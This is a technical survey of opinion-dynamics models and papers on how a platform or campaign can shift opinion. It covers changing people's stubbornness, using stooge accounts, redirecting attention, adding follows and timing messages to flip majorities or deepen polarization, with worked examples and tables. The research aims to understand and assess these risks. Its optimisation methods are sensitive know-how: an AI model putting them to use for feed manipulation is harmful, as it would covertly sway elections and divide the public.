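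If the operator can change only k people, the problem becomes NP-hard, and the greedy method loses its guarantee because returns do not always diminish. In the star with everyone's stubbornness at 0.5, lowering Sam's to 0.1 raises the average opinion by 0.086. If the operator has already lowered Tess's to 0.1, the same change to Sam raises the average by 0.099, because Rosa now hears less opposition and has more influence on Sam.

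### Flipping the majority

An operator who wants to win a vote needs to move the median past 0.5. Suppose that Rosa's innate opinion is 0.8, each of her four followers' is 0.3, and everyone has a = b = 0.5. Rosa settles at 0.63 and the followers at 0.47, so the proposal loses four to one even though the average is exactly 0.50. If Rosa becomes completely stubborn, she stays at 0.80 and the followers rise to 0.55, so the proposal wins five to nothing.

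Ristache, Spaeh and Tsourakakis (2025), in *Countering Election Sway*, study this problem on larger networks. Their operator knows the whole network and everyone's innate opinion, and turns selected people into "stooges" by making each one either completely stubborn or completely open. They prove that maximizing the median opinion with a given number of stooges is NP-hard. They also prove that if P and NP differ, as is widely conjectured, no efficient method can guarantee even a fixed fraction of the best result.

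The greedy method can also select changes that achieve little. For example, making a person with an innate opinion of exactly 0.5 completely stubborn might raise many neighbours from near 0 to just below 0.5. The median could rise considerably without any of those neighbours changing sides.

Ristache and colleagues therefore also tried methods that adjust many people's stubbornness by small amounts. One replaces the median with a smooth approximation, which makes it possible to calculate which small changes help most. Another gives each opinion a score that rises gradually around 0.5 instead of jumping there. To compare these methods with stooges, they measured the total change in stubbornness. Everyone started at 0.5, so turning one person into a stooge counted as a change of 0.5.

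The tests covered the social network of a karate club and networks of people who had posted about particular topics, linked by who followed or retweeted whom. The table lists some of these networks before any intervention. The operator tried to raise a network's median if it was below 0.5 and lower it if it was above.

| Network | People | Median | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 2,134 | 0.05 | 0.49 |
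| Beefban | 1,610 | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| Gunsense | 7,106 | 0.11 | 0.48 |
| Vaccination | 3,409 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| War in Ukraine | 3,409 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Baltimore | 3,902 | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| Karate club | 34 | 0.46 | 0.47 |

Converting a small percentage of people changed the median drastically in many of the real networks. The smooth approximation method needed the smallest budget on most of them. Among the methods that pick individual stooges, the greedy method was effective, but on some networks it needed more people than choosing those with the most links or the most central positions.

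These results show that a close vote can be fragile, but they are weaker evidence about how far individual opinions can move. The Russia network had a median of 0.05 and an average of 0.49, which suggests two camps of nearly equal size at opposite ends of the scale. If a small number of people change sides, the median can jump across most of the scale. Most of the networks also started with innate opinions of exactly 0 or 1, which the researchers took from the sentiment of people's posts. They assumed a stubbornness of 0.5. A real operator would also need a way to make someone completely stubborn or completely open.

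### Not knowing what people think

All these methods are more effective when the operator knows people's opinions. Changing someone's innate opinion from s to 1 raises the average by their influence share × (1 − s), so a very influential person who already agrees is a poor target. In the star with a = b = 0.5, if the followers' innate opinions are 0, Rosa is the best target unless her own is above 0.625. If hers is 0.9, an operator who picks her only for her position gains 0.04 instead of the 0.15 available from a follower.

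Tests by Gionis and colleagues give some idea of how often this matters. They imagined a campaign to promote data mining among researchers, and set each researcher's innate opinion by the number of data-mining keywords in their work. One method chose the people with the most co-authors and ignored opinions, while another favoured people who had both many co-authors and low opinions. The two performed almost identically on a network of 635,585 computer scientists, because well-connected researchers tended to have low opinions anyway. On a network of 45,329 authors, ignoring opinions gave clearly worse results. Choosing people only for their low opinions did very badly on both networks. Knowing people's links was therefore more useful than knowing their opinions in these tests, though keywords in papers are only a rough measure of opinion.

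Opinions affect targeting differently when an operator wants quick results. Li and Solimine (2025), in *Coarse targeting in social networks*, model a planner who sends everyone the same message but chooses how much of it each person sees, which a feed could easily do. The planner wants opinions to be close to its target at every step, with early steps counting more. They applied the model to Facebook friendships between US states and survey data on climate change. The best plan gave Texas more exposure than its network position would suggest and California less, although the two are similarly central. It also favoured some states with moderate opinions, such as Michigan, over more extreme ones, such as Utah, because moderate, well-connected states can influence isolated pockets of disagreement.

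A campaign that starts without knowing users' opinions can also learn about them as it runs. Miyauchi and colleagues describe work by Liu and colleagues on campaigns that refine their estimates of these opinions over several rounds of choosing targets. They also describe methods from Das and colleagues that use the network and the opinions people express to estimate how susceptible they are. A platform that records every click starts with much better information than an outside campaign.

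### Two campaigns on one network

So far, the operator has faced little competition. Now suppose that two campaigns compete in an evenly mixed population where everyone has a stubbornness of 0.30 and innate opinions average 0.50. One campaign, with a weight of 0.05, pushes opinions towards 1, and a rival with its own weight pushes them towards 0. People give the rest of their weight to their peers.

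| Weight of the rival | Final average | Share of the unopposed shift that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.571 | 100% |
| 0.01 | 0.556 | 78% |
| 0.025 | 0.533 | 47% |
| 0.05 | 0.500 | 0% |
| 0.10 | 0.444 | Opinion moves the other way |

A rival with half the weight cancels about half the shift, and an equal rival cancels all of it. But two equal campaigns can still move opinion, because together they pull everyone towards the midpoint between their positions. If innate opinions averaged 0.40, for example, the two campaigns would move the average to 0.425.

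When campaigns compete for particular people, it matters which campaign reaches them first. In the star with a = b = 0.5 and all innate opinions at 0.5, a campaign that holds Rosa at 1 raises the average to 0.80. If a rival then holds Sam at 0, the average falls to 0.65. To cancel the first campaign's effect and return the average to 0.50, the rival must also hold a second follower at 0.

Game theorists study what happens when each side anticipates the other. Miyauchi and colleagues describe several of these games:

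- Grabisch and colleagues let two sides with fixed, opposing opinions each add a link to one person in a DeGroot network.
- Dhamal and colleagues give two camps limited budgets to divide among people, and consider both simultaneous choices and one camp moving first.
- Chen and colleagues let two players change innate opinions, and show how a player can learn over repeated rounds to do nearly as well as possible against a capable opponent.

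In the simplest games, one side's gain is the other's loss. If both sides also have the same budget, access and initial support, and choose at the same time, neither can expect to do better than the other, because both can use the same strategies. Lasting control therefore requires an advantage, such as a larger budget, better information or earlier access to influential people.

The feed's owner has an advantage over other campaigns because it also decides how many people see its rivals. In the table above, an owner that cut an equally strong rival's weight from 0.05 to 0.01 would move the average from 0.500 to 0.556 without strengthening its own campaign.

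## Gains from changing who sees whom

A platform can change the influence network, W, by reducing the number of people who see a rival campaign, recommending accounts, reranking friends' posts or hiding posts. Hiding posts can have effects that last after the platform stops hiding them. None of these methods changes innate opinions or requires the platform to have its own message.

### An administrator who reduces disagreement

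Chitra and Musco (2019), in *Understanding Filter Bubbles and Polarization in Social Networks*, add a network administrator to the Friedkin–Johnsen model. The administrator wants people to see content they agree with, on the theory that this keeps them engaged, so it tries to minimize disagreement:

disagreement = Σ (weight of the link) × (difference in opinion)²

The sum covers every linked pair. In each round, opinions settle, the administrator adjusts the link weights, and opinions settle again. Each person's total link weight must stay the same, so the administrator can't succeed just by making people interact less. The overall change must also stay below a fraction ε of the size of the original weights, where both are measured as the square root of the sum of squares.

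Chitra and Musco ran the model on two real networks. One has 548 Twitter users who discussed the 2013 Delhi elections, with 3,638 links between users who had interacted. The other has 556 people who posted in Reddit's politics forum, with 8,969 links between people who had also posted in the same two other forums. Each person's opinion was estimated from the sentiment of their posts. With ε at 0.5, polarization, measured as the sum of everyone's squared distance from the average opinion, rose about 700-fold on Reddit and 60-fold on Twitter.

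The administrator can raise polarization a great deal without aiming to. In the model, the sum of polarization, twice the disagreement, and the total squared distance between final and innate opinions is constant. People who hear mostly from those who agree with them drift back towards their innate opinions, which shrinks that distance, so polarization can rise. On Reddit, disagreement, which the administrator was trying to reduce, also rose whenever ε was below 0.7.

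Polarization can rise 700-fold only if opinions start in near-perfect agreement. It is highest when half the population is at each end of the scale, so on a 0-to-1 scale the standard deviation must have started below 0.02. The model produces such close agreement because, as in the version that Gionis and colleagues use, someone with d links of weight 1 has a stubbornness of only 1/(1 + d). That is 0.03 for the Reddit network's average of 32 links and 0.07 for the Twitter network's average of 13. This difference may be why Twitter was more resilient.

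Chitra and Musco call this state a "fragile consensus". They prove that if two equal communities have opposite innate opinions, polarization depends on the number of links between the communities and hardly at all on the number within them. If each person has k links to the other community, the two communities' opinions settle about 1/(1 + 2k) of the scale apart. Cutting k from 5 to 1 widens the gap from 0.09 to 0.33.

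The working equation makes it possible to set stubbornness separately. Suppose there is no feed stance, everyone has the same stubbornness, and each person gives a share h of their peer attention to the other group. If the groups' innate opinions are 0 and 1, then

gap between the groups = a / (a + 2bh)

| Peer attention to the other group | Gap if a = 0.03 | Gap if a = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.03 | 0.30 |
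| 10% | 0.13 | 0.68 |
| 5% | 0.24 | 0.81 |
| 1% | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

Reducing cross-group attention from 10% to 1% multiplies polarization by about 21 in the first population but by only 2 in the second, which was already divided. The huge increases on Reddit and Twitter therefore depend on very low stubbornness, which Chitra and Musco assumed rather than measured.

The proposed remedy adds a penalty to the administrator's objective, proportional to the sum of squared link weights. Since each person's total weight is fixed, the penalty is lowest when attention is spread evenly, so it discourages the administrator from concentrating anyone's attention on a few like-minded contacts. With the penalty, polarization rose by at most 4% at any ε, and disagreement by at most 5%. The model only assumes that engagement follows agreement, so these results don't show whether a platform would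 lose as little engagement.

Recommending new links can have a similar effect to reweighting existing ones. Miyauchi and colleagues describe work by Bhalla and colleagues in which suggesting friends of friends, combined with users' preference for agreement, wears away the links between groups. They also cite Wang and Kleinberg's result that recommending relevant content need not conflict with reducing polarization.

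### Networks that are easy to divide

Some operators want discord for its own sake, as US prosecutors alleged of Russia's Internet Research Agency. *Adversarial Perturbations of Opinion Dynamics in Networks* (Gaitonde, Kleinberg and Tardos, 2020) models a population that starts in full agreement and an adversary who changes innate opinions by a limited total amount. The adversary does not change the links, but the results show in which networks a given disturbance does the most harm.

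Any disturbance is a mix of patterns, and each pattern has a number λ, an eigenvalue of the graph Laplacian. This is a table with each person's total link weight on the diagonal and the negative of each link weight elsewhere. λ is small for a pattern in which two loosely connected groups oppose each other and large for one in which close contacts do. In the version of the model that Chitra and Musco use, a pattern keeps 1/(1 + λ) of its strength after people have influenced one another. A pattern of total squared size 1 then produces the following amounts.

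| λ | Strength that survives | Polarization | Disagreement between contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

An adversary who wants polarization should split the network where it is most weakly connected. This split creates little disagreement between contacts, because few links cross it. Setting close contacts against each other also creates little disagreement, because their opinions soon converge. The most disagreement comes from a pattern of division between these two extremes. Gaitonde and colleagues prove that any of the network's patterns can be the best one, depending on how much weight people give their innate opinions.

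Gaitonde and colleagues also consider people who form opinions online but argue with neighbours and coworkers offline. An adversary is much more powerful if the online and offline networks divide people along different lines, since online influence then does little to reduce differences between people who meet in person. The researchers regard the exceptions as somewhat artificial.

Chen and Rácz (2020), in *Network disruption*, instead limit the number of accounts an adversary can take over. The adversary can give its k accounts any innate opinions, and the best choice for each is always 0 or 1. Polarization can rise by at most 3k. Since polarization in a population of n cannot exceed n/4, taking a united population to complete division would require at least a twelfth of all accounts. Disagreement can rise by at most 8k times the largest total link weight of any person, so the limit is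 looser in networks with big hubs.

In experiments on artificial networks and on Reddit and Twitter data, the damage grew roughly in proportion to k. Taking over the accounts with opinions closest to the average was often nearly as effective as a greedy search that used the whole network and everyone's opinions. In several settings, the damage grew steadily even when the accounts were chosen at random. Disruption therefore seems to need much less information than precise control.

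In *Towards Consensus* (2022), Rácz and Rigobon look for links that would make a network harder to divide. They change a few links by a large amount, whereas Chitra and Musco's administrator can change many by a little. According to Miyauchi and colleagues, Rácz and Rigobon found that well-connected networks have little polarization relative to people's innate opinions. But strengthening a single link can raise or lower polarization.

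### Redirecting attention to one side

In the models of Chitra and Musco and of Chen and Rácz, influence is mutual and the average final opinion equals the average innate opinion. Changing links can move people's opinions further apart or closer together, but it cannot change the average.

Following on social media usually runs one way, which removes this protection. Suppose a platform redirects a share r of everyone's peer attention to accounts that always express full support. In the working equation without a separate feed stance, those accounts have the same effect as a feed with a weight of b × r, so

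pull = br / (a + br)

The following table assumes that a = 0.30, b = 0.70, the average innate opinion is 0.40, and people all listen equally to one another apart from the redirected attention.

| Peer attention redirected | Pull | Final average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 1% | 0.02 | 0.41 |
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| 10% | 0.19 | 0.51 |
| 25% | 0.37 | 0.62 |

Redirecting about 7% of peer attention to supporters of the feed's stance has the same pull, 1/7, as a feed weight of 0.05. An estimate of a feed's influence should therefore include the people it promotes as well as the stance it shows. But the supporters must already exist, and their opinions must not drift towards those of their new audience.

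When people aren't stubborn, much smaller changes can be enough to distort the final outcome. *Adversarial attacks on voter model dynamics in complex networks* (2021) slightly alters link weights in the voter model, in which opinions are yes or no. A person whose contacts are evenly divided normally has a 50% chance of switching sides. A perturbation of size 0.01 raises that to 50.5% for people on one side and lowers it to 49.5% for people on the other. This bias can distort the outcome especially in large, dense networks, presumably because chance fluctuations there are smaller relative to a constant bias.

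### Reversing a majority with new links

Biondi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Rewiring the Majority*, ask how many new follows it would take to move the median opinion across 0.5. Ristache and colleagues had pursued the same goal by changing people's stubbornness. In Biondi and colleagues' model, users divide the attention they give to peers equally among the accounts they follow, so each new follow also takes attention away from the old ones.

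Suppose Yusuf has a stubbornness of 0.2 and an innate opinion of 0.40, and follows four accounts that average 0.40. If he starts following an account at 0.90, his peer average rises to 0.50 and his opinion to 0.2 × 0.40 + 0.8 × 0.50 = 0.48. If he already followed 100 accounts with the same average, adding one at 0.90 would raise his opinion by only 0.004, and he would need to add 25 such accounts to reach 0.48. The number of new links needed to shift an opinion by a given amount therefore grows with the number a person already has.

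Finding the smallest set of new follows that flips the median is NP-hard, even if everyone is equally stubborn and all innate opinions are 0 or 1. The proof uses the vertex cover problem, which involves choosing at most k points in a network so that every link has at least one chosen end. Biondi and colleagues turn each point into two opposed users who follow only each other, and each link into a user who follows one member of each of the two corresponding pairs. If one member of a pair follows a supporter, both members cross the threshold, and so does every link user who follows that pair. They size the groups so that k new follows win the majority only if the chosen pairs cover every link. A fast method for finding the smallest set of follows would therefore also solve vertex cover quickly.

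In practice, an operator has to use approximate methods, and Biondi and colleagues test four:

- Two methods, Huber and Sigmoid, apply the smooth approximations of Ristache and colleagues to links. They let links have fractional strength, adjust those strengths, and then add the links with the highest values.
- OAES ranks each possible follow by how close the follower is to the threshold and how much more favourable the new account is than those the person already follows.
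- OAES-Aware also gives preference to accounts that are themselves well past the threshold.

They compare these with simpler rules, such as recommending the most-followed accounts. One rule, Opinion-PR, multiplies an account's innate opinion by its PageRank, a measure of influence that gives more weight to followers who are themselves influential.

Each method reversed the majority on some networks and failed on others. The table gives the smallest successful additions that Biondi and colleagues report for three networks with observed opinions, assuming everyone has a stubbornness of 0.2. Polblogs is a network of political blogs and the hyperlinks between them.

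| Network | Users | Original links | Links added | New links per user | Successful method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 553 | 17,938 | 5% | 1.6 | Five methods |
| Polblogs | 1,224 | 19,184 | 11% | 1.7 | Huber |
| Twitter | 548 | 7,276 | 27% | 3.6 | Opinion-PR |

These networks are sparse by the standards of a modern platform, so two or three new follows per person is a substantial increase. For someone who follows 300 accounts, a 27% increase means 81 more. Reddit also started close to the threshold.

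On Polblogs, none of the tested methods of changing people's stubbornness reversed the majority. Biondi and colleagues suggest this is because the blogs link mostly to others on their own side. Making someone more open has little effect if everyone they listen to already agrees with them, but a new link can bring in the other side's views directly.

On the other two networks, whether adding links or changing people's stubbornness takes less effort depends on how hard popular people are to influence. Biondi and colleagues counted each new link as 1 unit of effort and changing a person's stubbornness as ρ units per follower. Changing stubbornness took less effort on both networks when ρ was 1 or 2. Adding links took less effort on Twitter when ρ was 5, and on both networks when ρ was 10. These values are hypothetical, but a platform that already recommends accounts can probably add links more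 easily than it can change anyone's stubbornness.

#### Why the same number of links can succeed or fail

Controlled tests separated the effects of network shape, the placement of supporters, and susceptibility. Biondi and colleagues assigned favourable opinions to 20% of people, either the most central or a random selection. On the karate club network, several methods reversed the majority when the supporters were central, but none did when they were placed at random. On a Facebook network, central placement often produced a favourable majority before anyone added a link.

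In an artificial network of two communities, concentrating supporters in one community produced a lower starting median than scattering the same number of supporters, because their influence stayed inside their own group. But new links then moved the median further, since each could connect an outsider to a whole group of supporters who reinforced one another. When supporters' opinions ranged from 0.75 to 1 and everyone else's from 0 to 0.35, OAES-Aware typically reached the threshold at the largest budget tested. No method typically did so with scattered supporters.

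On a single network, the methods can succeed or fail depending on which people are most susceptible. Only 25.5% of the Twitter users had favourable opinions, but they tended to be central. When Biondi and colleagues made central people the most susceptible, no method succeeded, because the supporters drifted towards the majority. When central people were the most stubborn, several methods succeeded with fewer links than when everyone was equally stubborn. An operator therefore needs supporters who are well placed and hard to persuade, and opponents who are neither too stubborn nor too far from the threshold.

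Biondi and colleagues also assume that users accept every recommended link. If users accepted only a tenth of them, adding the 2,110 or so links needed on Polblogs would take about 21,000 recommendations, or 17 per blog. It could be harder in practice, because the method needs people to follow accounts they disagree with. Experiments on live feeds are a better guide to whether they do. A feed can partly avoid this problem by showing users posts from accounts they don't follow.

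The evidence is also less varied than you might expect from the number of papers, because Chitra and Musco, Chen and Rácz, and Biondi and colleagues all use the same two small Reddit and Twitter datasets.

### Bringing everyone to one opinion

Changing link strengths can also steer a population to a chosen consensus, at least in a model without innate opinions. *Steering opinion dynamics through control of social networks* considers a controller that can gradually strengthen or weaken any link. The target must lie between the lowest and highest current opinions, because people only move towards one another. If one person is below the target and everyone else is above it, that person may cross it before the controller can weaken their links, and the target can then never be reached.

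In a simple strategy, the controller compares the average opinion with a target, giving more weight to people whom others listen to more. If the average is above the target, the controller strengthens everyone's links to people whose opinions are below the average and weakens links to people above it. In 10,000 simulations, opinions always reached consensus, and the strategy reliably brought them to targets between about 0.25 and 0.75 on a 0-to-1 scale. For targets nearer the ends, the error grew almost in proportion to how far the target was outside that range.

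The same strategy failed in examples where people ignored opinions too far from their own, because it sometimes connected people who would not listen to each other. A more elaborate method, which calculated the whole course of opinion in advance, succeeded with 50 people. It mainly linked people whose opinions were close enough for one to influence the other, and stopped acting before they fully agreed. But it changed many links and needed perfect information about everyone. These results are weak evidence about lasting control of a real public, since people with innate opinions would drift apart again unless the altered network kept them together.

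### Changing the topics in a timeline

A feed usually chooses posts, not links. Zhou, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling the Impact of Timeline Algorithms on Opinion Dynamics Using Low-rank Updates*, connect the two with a pair of tables. One gives the share of each user's timeline devoted to each topic, and the other gives the share of each topic's posts that come from each author. Multiplying them gives the share of one user's timeline that another user wrote:

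share of i's timeline written by j = Σ over topics (topic's share of i's timeline × j's share of the topic)

If 20% of Maya's timeline is about housing and Olek writes 5% of the housing posts it draws on, Olek's housing posts make up 1% of her timeline. Zhou and colleagues add these connections to the existing network. They also add matching influence from readers to authors, since authors respond to their audiences.

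The test data came from X and covered 27,058 users and 268,860 links, with estimates of users' opinions. The timeline connections added 10% to the total link weight, and the algorithm could change each topic's share of a user's timeline by up to 10 percentage points. Its objective was to minimize the sum of polarization and disagreement, which fell by 6.6%. When the algorithm could not adjust political topics, the sum fell by 2.3%. Because the method converges on the best solution, these figures are close to the largest reductions such changes could achieve in the model.

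The algorithm did this by promoting controversial topics, which brought people from opposing sides into contact. A simpler method that promoted uncontroversial topics reduced the total by only 0.3%. The model assumes that contact always brings people closer, so promoting controversial topics would be poor advice for a platform if its users react against opposing views.

The six or seven percent change is far smaller than the 700-fold increase, although both results come from versions of the Friedkin–Johnsen model. Zhou and colleagues were trying to reduce division, and their algorithm controlled only a small part of the total influence. Their setup is closer to how a feed operates, so it is the better starting point for estimating the effect of modest changes in ranking. Estimating the risk from a hostile operator would require running the same model with the aim of increasing division.

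### Network features to measure

The amount of attention that crosses between groups is the feature that recurs most often, and it is much more informative than the number of links within each group. Cutting links can quickly divide groups with different innate opinions when only a few links connect them. If the groups are already separate, adding links has a larger effect than cutting them.

Low stubbornness across the population makes agreement fragile, and stubborn, widely followed supporters give an operator people to direct attention towards. An assessor's breakdown by group should therefore also show how many followers people have and how many people are near 0.5.

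The number of accounts people already follow determines how much effect one recommendation can have. For a feed that controls most of what its users see, the share of attention it can redirect is a more useful measure than the number of links it can add, and that share can be used directly as r in the pull formula.

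## Thresholds, backfire and shifts that do not reverse

In the working equation, posts from the far end of the scale move people most, half the push produces half the shift, and opinions go back to where they were once the push ends. Any of this may fail if people discount views far from their own. A strong push may then do nothing or backfire where a milder one would work, and a temporary change may have a permanent effect. The evidence comes from proofs and simulations, each of which depends on an assumption about how people treat messages they disagree with.

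### Messages too distant to count

Suppose three people in a bounded-confidence model hold opinions of 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40, and ignore any opinion further than d = 0.20 from their own. A campaign sends one message per round, which counts as one more opinion. A message at 0.90 is out of range for all three, so they average only one another's opinions, move to 0.30 and stay there, however often the campaign repeats the message.

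A series of nearer messages takes all three past the halfway line.

| Round | Message | First person | Second person | Third person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 0.575 | 0.425 | 0.425 | 0.425 |
| 4 | 0.625 | 0.475 | 0.475 | 0.475 |
| 5 | 0.675 | 0.525 | 0.525 | 0.525 |

The message in round 1 is too far from the first person's opinion to affect it, but averaging with the other two people brings that opinion within range of the next message.

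Even a campaign that never changes its message can move the group further by aiming for a smaller shift. A constant message at 0.50 eventually brings everyone to 0.50. A constant message at 0.60 reaches only the third person, and only in the first round, so the group settles at 0.325.

Finding the best series of messages is hard. *Optimal Opinion Control* (Hegselmann, König and colleagues, 2014) studied 11 voters spaced evenly from 0 to 1, with d = 0.15 and one message per round. The campaign wanted as many voters as possible between 0.375 and 0.625, where three of them already stood. The best one-round plan left the number at three, while the best three-round plan raised it to five and the best ten-round plan to all 11. For seven, eight and nine rounds, the researchers found plans that won eight voters but could not establish whether better ones existed. The early messages in the best plans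 usually sat at the edge of some voter's range, to pull that voter as far as possible, but the plans had no other obvious pattern.

More rounds did not always win more voters. With one randomly drawn set of starting opinions, the best plan won five voters in two rounds but only three voters in three rounds.

These plans are also fragile. One that seemed to win 10 of the 11 voters won only 4 when Hegselmann and colleagues recalculated it without rounding errors. The problem is worse when voters are evenly spaced, because many of them are then almost exactly at the limit of one another's range. But an operator's estimates of real people's opinions would contain much larger errors than a computer's rounding.

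Hegselmann and colleagues also prove that, away from the ends of the scale, a campaign can bring all n voters into any target range within (2n + 1)/d + 2 rounds. This limit is about 155 rounds for 11 voters and 13 million for a million voters. It grows with the population because the message is only one of the opinions a voter hears. A feed with a fixed weight does not have this problem.

The result does not depend on a sharp cutoff. In *Generalized Opinion Dynamics from Local Optimization Rules*, Chatterjee, Sarwate and Vishwanath (2014) let the weight of an opinion decline gradually with distance. An outsider can still steer the group by adding a fake participant each round and choosing its position with a simple greedy rule. The time this takes is within a constant factor of the shortest possible.

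### What a threshold does to the estimate

None of these voters has an innate opinion, so nothing pulls them back between messages. Adding a threshold to the working equation gives a more cautious answer. Suppose everyone has the same innate opinion and the same weights, and ignores posts more than d from their current opinion. The feed's best strategy is to keep its stance exactly d ahead of them. Each round, the feed then adds c × d, while the innate opinion takes back a × the distance moved so far. These balance at

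largest shift = c × d / a

unless the feed reaches the end of the scale first. The table uses the earlier values a = 0.30, b = 0.65 and c = 0.05, with an innate opinion of 0.40.

| People ignore posts further away than | Largest shift |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.017 |
| 0.2 | 0.033 |
| 0.4 | 0.067 |
| No limit | 0.086 |

With d = 0.2, the threshold removes more than half of the shift that the linear model predicts. A feed that always shows full support does not shift opinion, because 1 is too far from 0.40. A constant stance at 0.60 shifts opinion by 0.029, nearly as much as a stance that keeps moving ahead of people's opinions. Moving the stance gradually therefore matters mainly for people who are barely stubborn. As stubbornness (a) approaches zero, the limit on the shift disappears, and a feed that moves gradually can lead people across the whole scale.

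### Timing and visibility

A message can reach people through their contacts even if they would ignore it when they received it directly. *How does propaganda influence the opinion dynamics of a population?* (2017) describes how extremist propaganda aimed only at people who are already extreme can turn others into extremists through their contacts. In its simulations, the best counter-message was neither the complete opposite of the propaganda nor a centrist one.

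The frequency of a message therefore has two opposing effects. *Opinion Dynamics: Models, Extensions and External Effects* (2016) reviews a model in which people meet in pairs and also receive an outside message from time to time. An extreme message can win over a close-minded population only if people receive it often enough but still have time to influence one another between exposures. If people are too close-minded, the message never wins over everyone.

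Slow change can also reach more people. Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026) explain in *Opinion Dynamics: Statistical Physics and Beyond* that, in the same kind of pairwise model, people who move only a little at each meeting spend longer at intermediate positions, where they can draw in others from the extremes. When everyone moves quickly, no one stays at those positions long enough to do this, and more people are left in extreme clusters.

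People who spread a message also need to keep their followers. *Control of kinetic opinion dynamics in popularity-adaptive social networks* (Albi, Calzola and Piu, 2025) simulates a population in which people lose followers if their views are far from the average. A quarter of the population are leaders, who start with many followers and opinions between 0.70 and 0.80 on a 0-to-1 scale. Everyone else starts between 0.05 and 0.45, and people influence each other only if their opinions are less than 0.4 apart.

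When a controller held the leaders near 0.75 but let their follower counts fall, the leaders lost their influence and merged into the majority. When it also protected their follower counts, the population moved towards 0.75. A feed's owner can provide that protection by deciding how widely to distribute the leaders' posts. But the leaders made up a quarter of the population, which is a very large group, and the pull was weaker with fewer leaders.

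Albi and colleagues also tested two opposing groups of leaders. When both groups made equal effort, opinion stayed split, with some people remaining in the centre. When one group was penalized 100 times as heavily for holding its position, the other won over all the uncommitted people. In the linear model, a weaker rival would still have cancelled part of the shift.

### A stronger broadcast that achieves less

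The model in *On personal recommendations in social networks* replaces the sharp threshold with a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, curve. Opinions run from −1 to 1, with 0 as neutral, and nobody has an innate opinion. With b as the peer weight, c as the feed weight and b + c = 1, the rule is

x_i(t+1) = b Σ_j w_ij x_j(t) + c u_i e^(−q(u_i − x_i(t))²)

Here q is people's sensitivity to disagreement. A recommendation counts in full when it equals a person's opinion, and its contribution shrinks towards zero as its distance from that opinion grows.

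Suppose q is 4 and a person's opinion is 0.50. A recommendation at 1 contributes 0.37, which pulls the opinion down because it is below 0.50. A recommendation at 0.68 contributes 0.60, which pulls it up.

If the feed shows everyone the same constant stance, the result depends on whether that stance exceeds a threshold, which is 0.7835 when q = 4. Below it, a group whose members start with the same opinion always ends at the feed's stance. Above it, a second resting point suddenly appears near neutral, along with a boundary that determines which of the two the group will reach. This change is called a fold bifurcation. The table gives the results of solving the equation for such a group.

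| Stance shown to everyone | Boundary | Final opinion if the group starts below the boundary | Final opinion if it starts above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | None | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.02 | 1.00 |

For a neutral group, raising the broadcast from 0.75 to 0.80 lowers the final opinion from 0.75 to 0.14. A group that starts at 0.50 and sees a broadcast at 0.90 ends at 0.05, further from the target than it began.

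Personal recommendations avoid this trap by staying close to each person's current opinion. The best next recommendation is

u_i = x_i/2 + √(x_i²/4 + 1/(2q)), up to a maximum of 1

With q = 4, this is 0.35 for a neutral person, 0.68 for someone at 0.50, and 1 for anyone above about 0.88. The paper proves that choosing each step this way brings everyone to full support from any starting point, and that no other sequence gets them closer by any given date. If the operator does not know q exactly, using the highest plausible value still works, though more slowly, while using too low a value can leave people stuck.

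The operator does not need a separate message for each person. By the same equations, showing everyone 0.58 until opinions settle, then 0.90, then 1 would also bring them to full support, because each stage leaves the group above the next boundary.

The backfire depends on an unusual assumption, that a rejected message still pulls a person toward neutrality. If the weight a message loses went to the person's current opinion instead, a constant broadcast would always reach its target eventually, although a neutral person would give a message at 1 less than 2% of its normal weight. The model also leaves out stubbornness. If it were added, with a = 0.30, c = 0.05 and lost weight going to the person's current opinion, the same bell curve would limit even a perfectly adjusted feed to a shift of about 0.02 on the 0-to-1 scale.

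### People who move away

In other models, a message far from a person's opinion pushes that person further away. Starnini and colleagues describe one by Jager and Amblard in which people move closer when their opinions are similar, ignore each other when they differ moderately, and move apart when the gap exceeds a second threshold. If that threshold is 0.5 and people move by a tenth of the gap, someone at 0.30 who sees a post at 0.90 falls to 0.24. An operator could therefore raise people's opinions by showing them posts far below their own.

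Repulsion between people can help an outside source win over a whole population. Starnini and colleagues also report work by Martins and colleagues in which some of the links between people were repulsive. The whole population eventually adopted the outside source's view, even when people listened only to opinions close to their own. Without the repulsive links, it would not have.

### A temporary cut with a lasting result

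Hata, Lambiotte and colleagues (2025), in *Manipulating Collective Opinion through Social Network Intervention*, study a platform that sends no message and only changes how much users interact. An opinion can be any positive or negative number. Its sign shows which side the person is on and its size shows how strongly they feel. It changes continuously:

dx_i/dt = −x_i + (K/N) Σ_j A_ij g_ij tanh(α x_j)

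The term −x_i makes opinions fade towards neutral when nobody reinforces them. K is the strength of interaction, N is the number of users, and A_ij is 1 if users i and j have a link and 0 otherwise. g_ij is 1 if their opinions are within a tolerance d of each other and 0 otherwise. The tanh function levels off at −1 and 1, which limits any one person's influence. α is how controversial the issue is, and when it is high, even a mild opinion strongly affects others.

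People with similar views therefore do more than converge in this model. They push one another further in the direction they already lean. The population can end up in one of three states:

- neutral consensus, where everyone returns to 0;
- radicalization, where most people end up on the same side;
- polarization, where two opposing camps persist.

In a random network where each pair of users has a link with probability p, everyone returns to neutral if

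Kα < 1/p

Above that limit, opinion can become one-sided. Polarization is also possible if

d < K p tanh(αd/2)

In simulations with 400 users averaging 20 links each, p was about 0.05, so 1/p was about 20. With α and d both at 1, K = 10 produced neutral consensus and K = 30 produced a one-sided population. K = 50 produced either a one-sided or a polarized population, depending on where opinions started.

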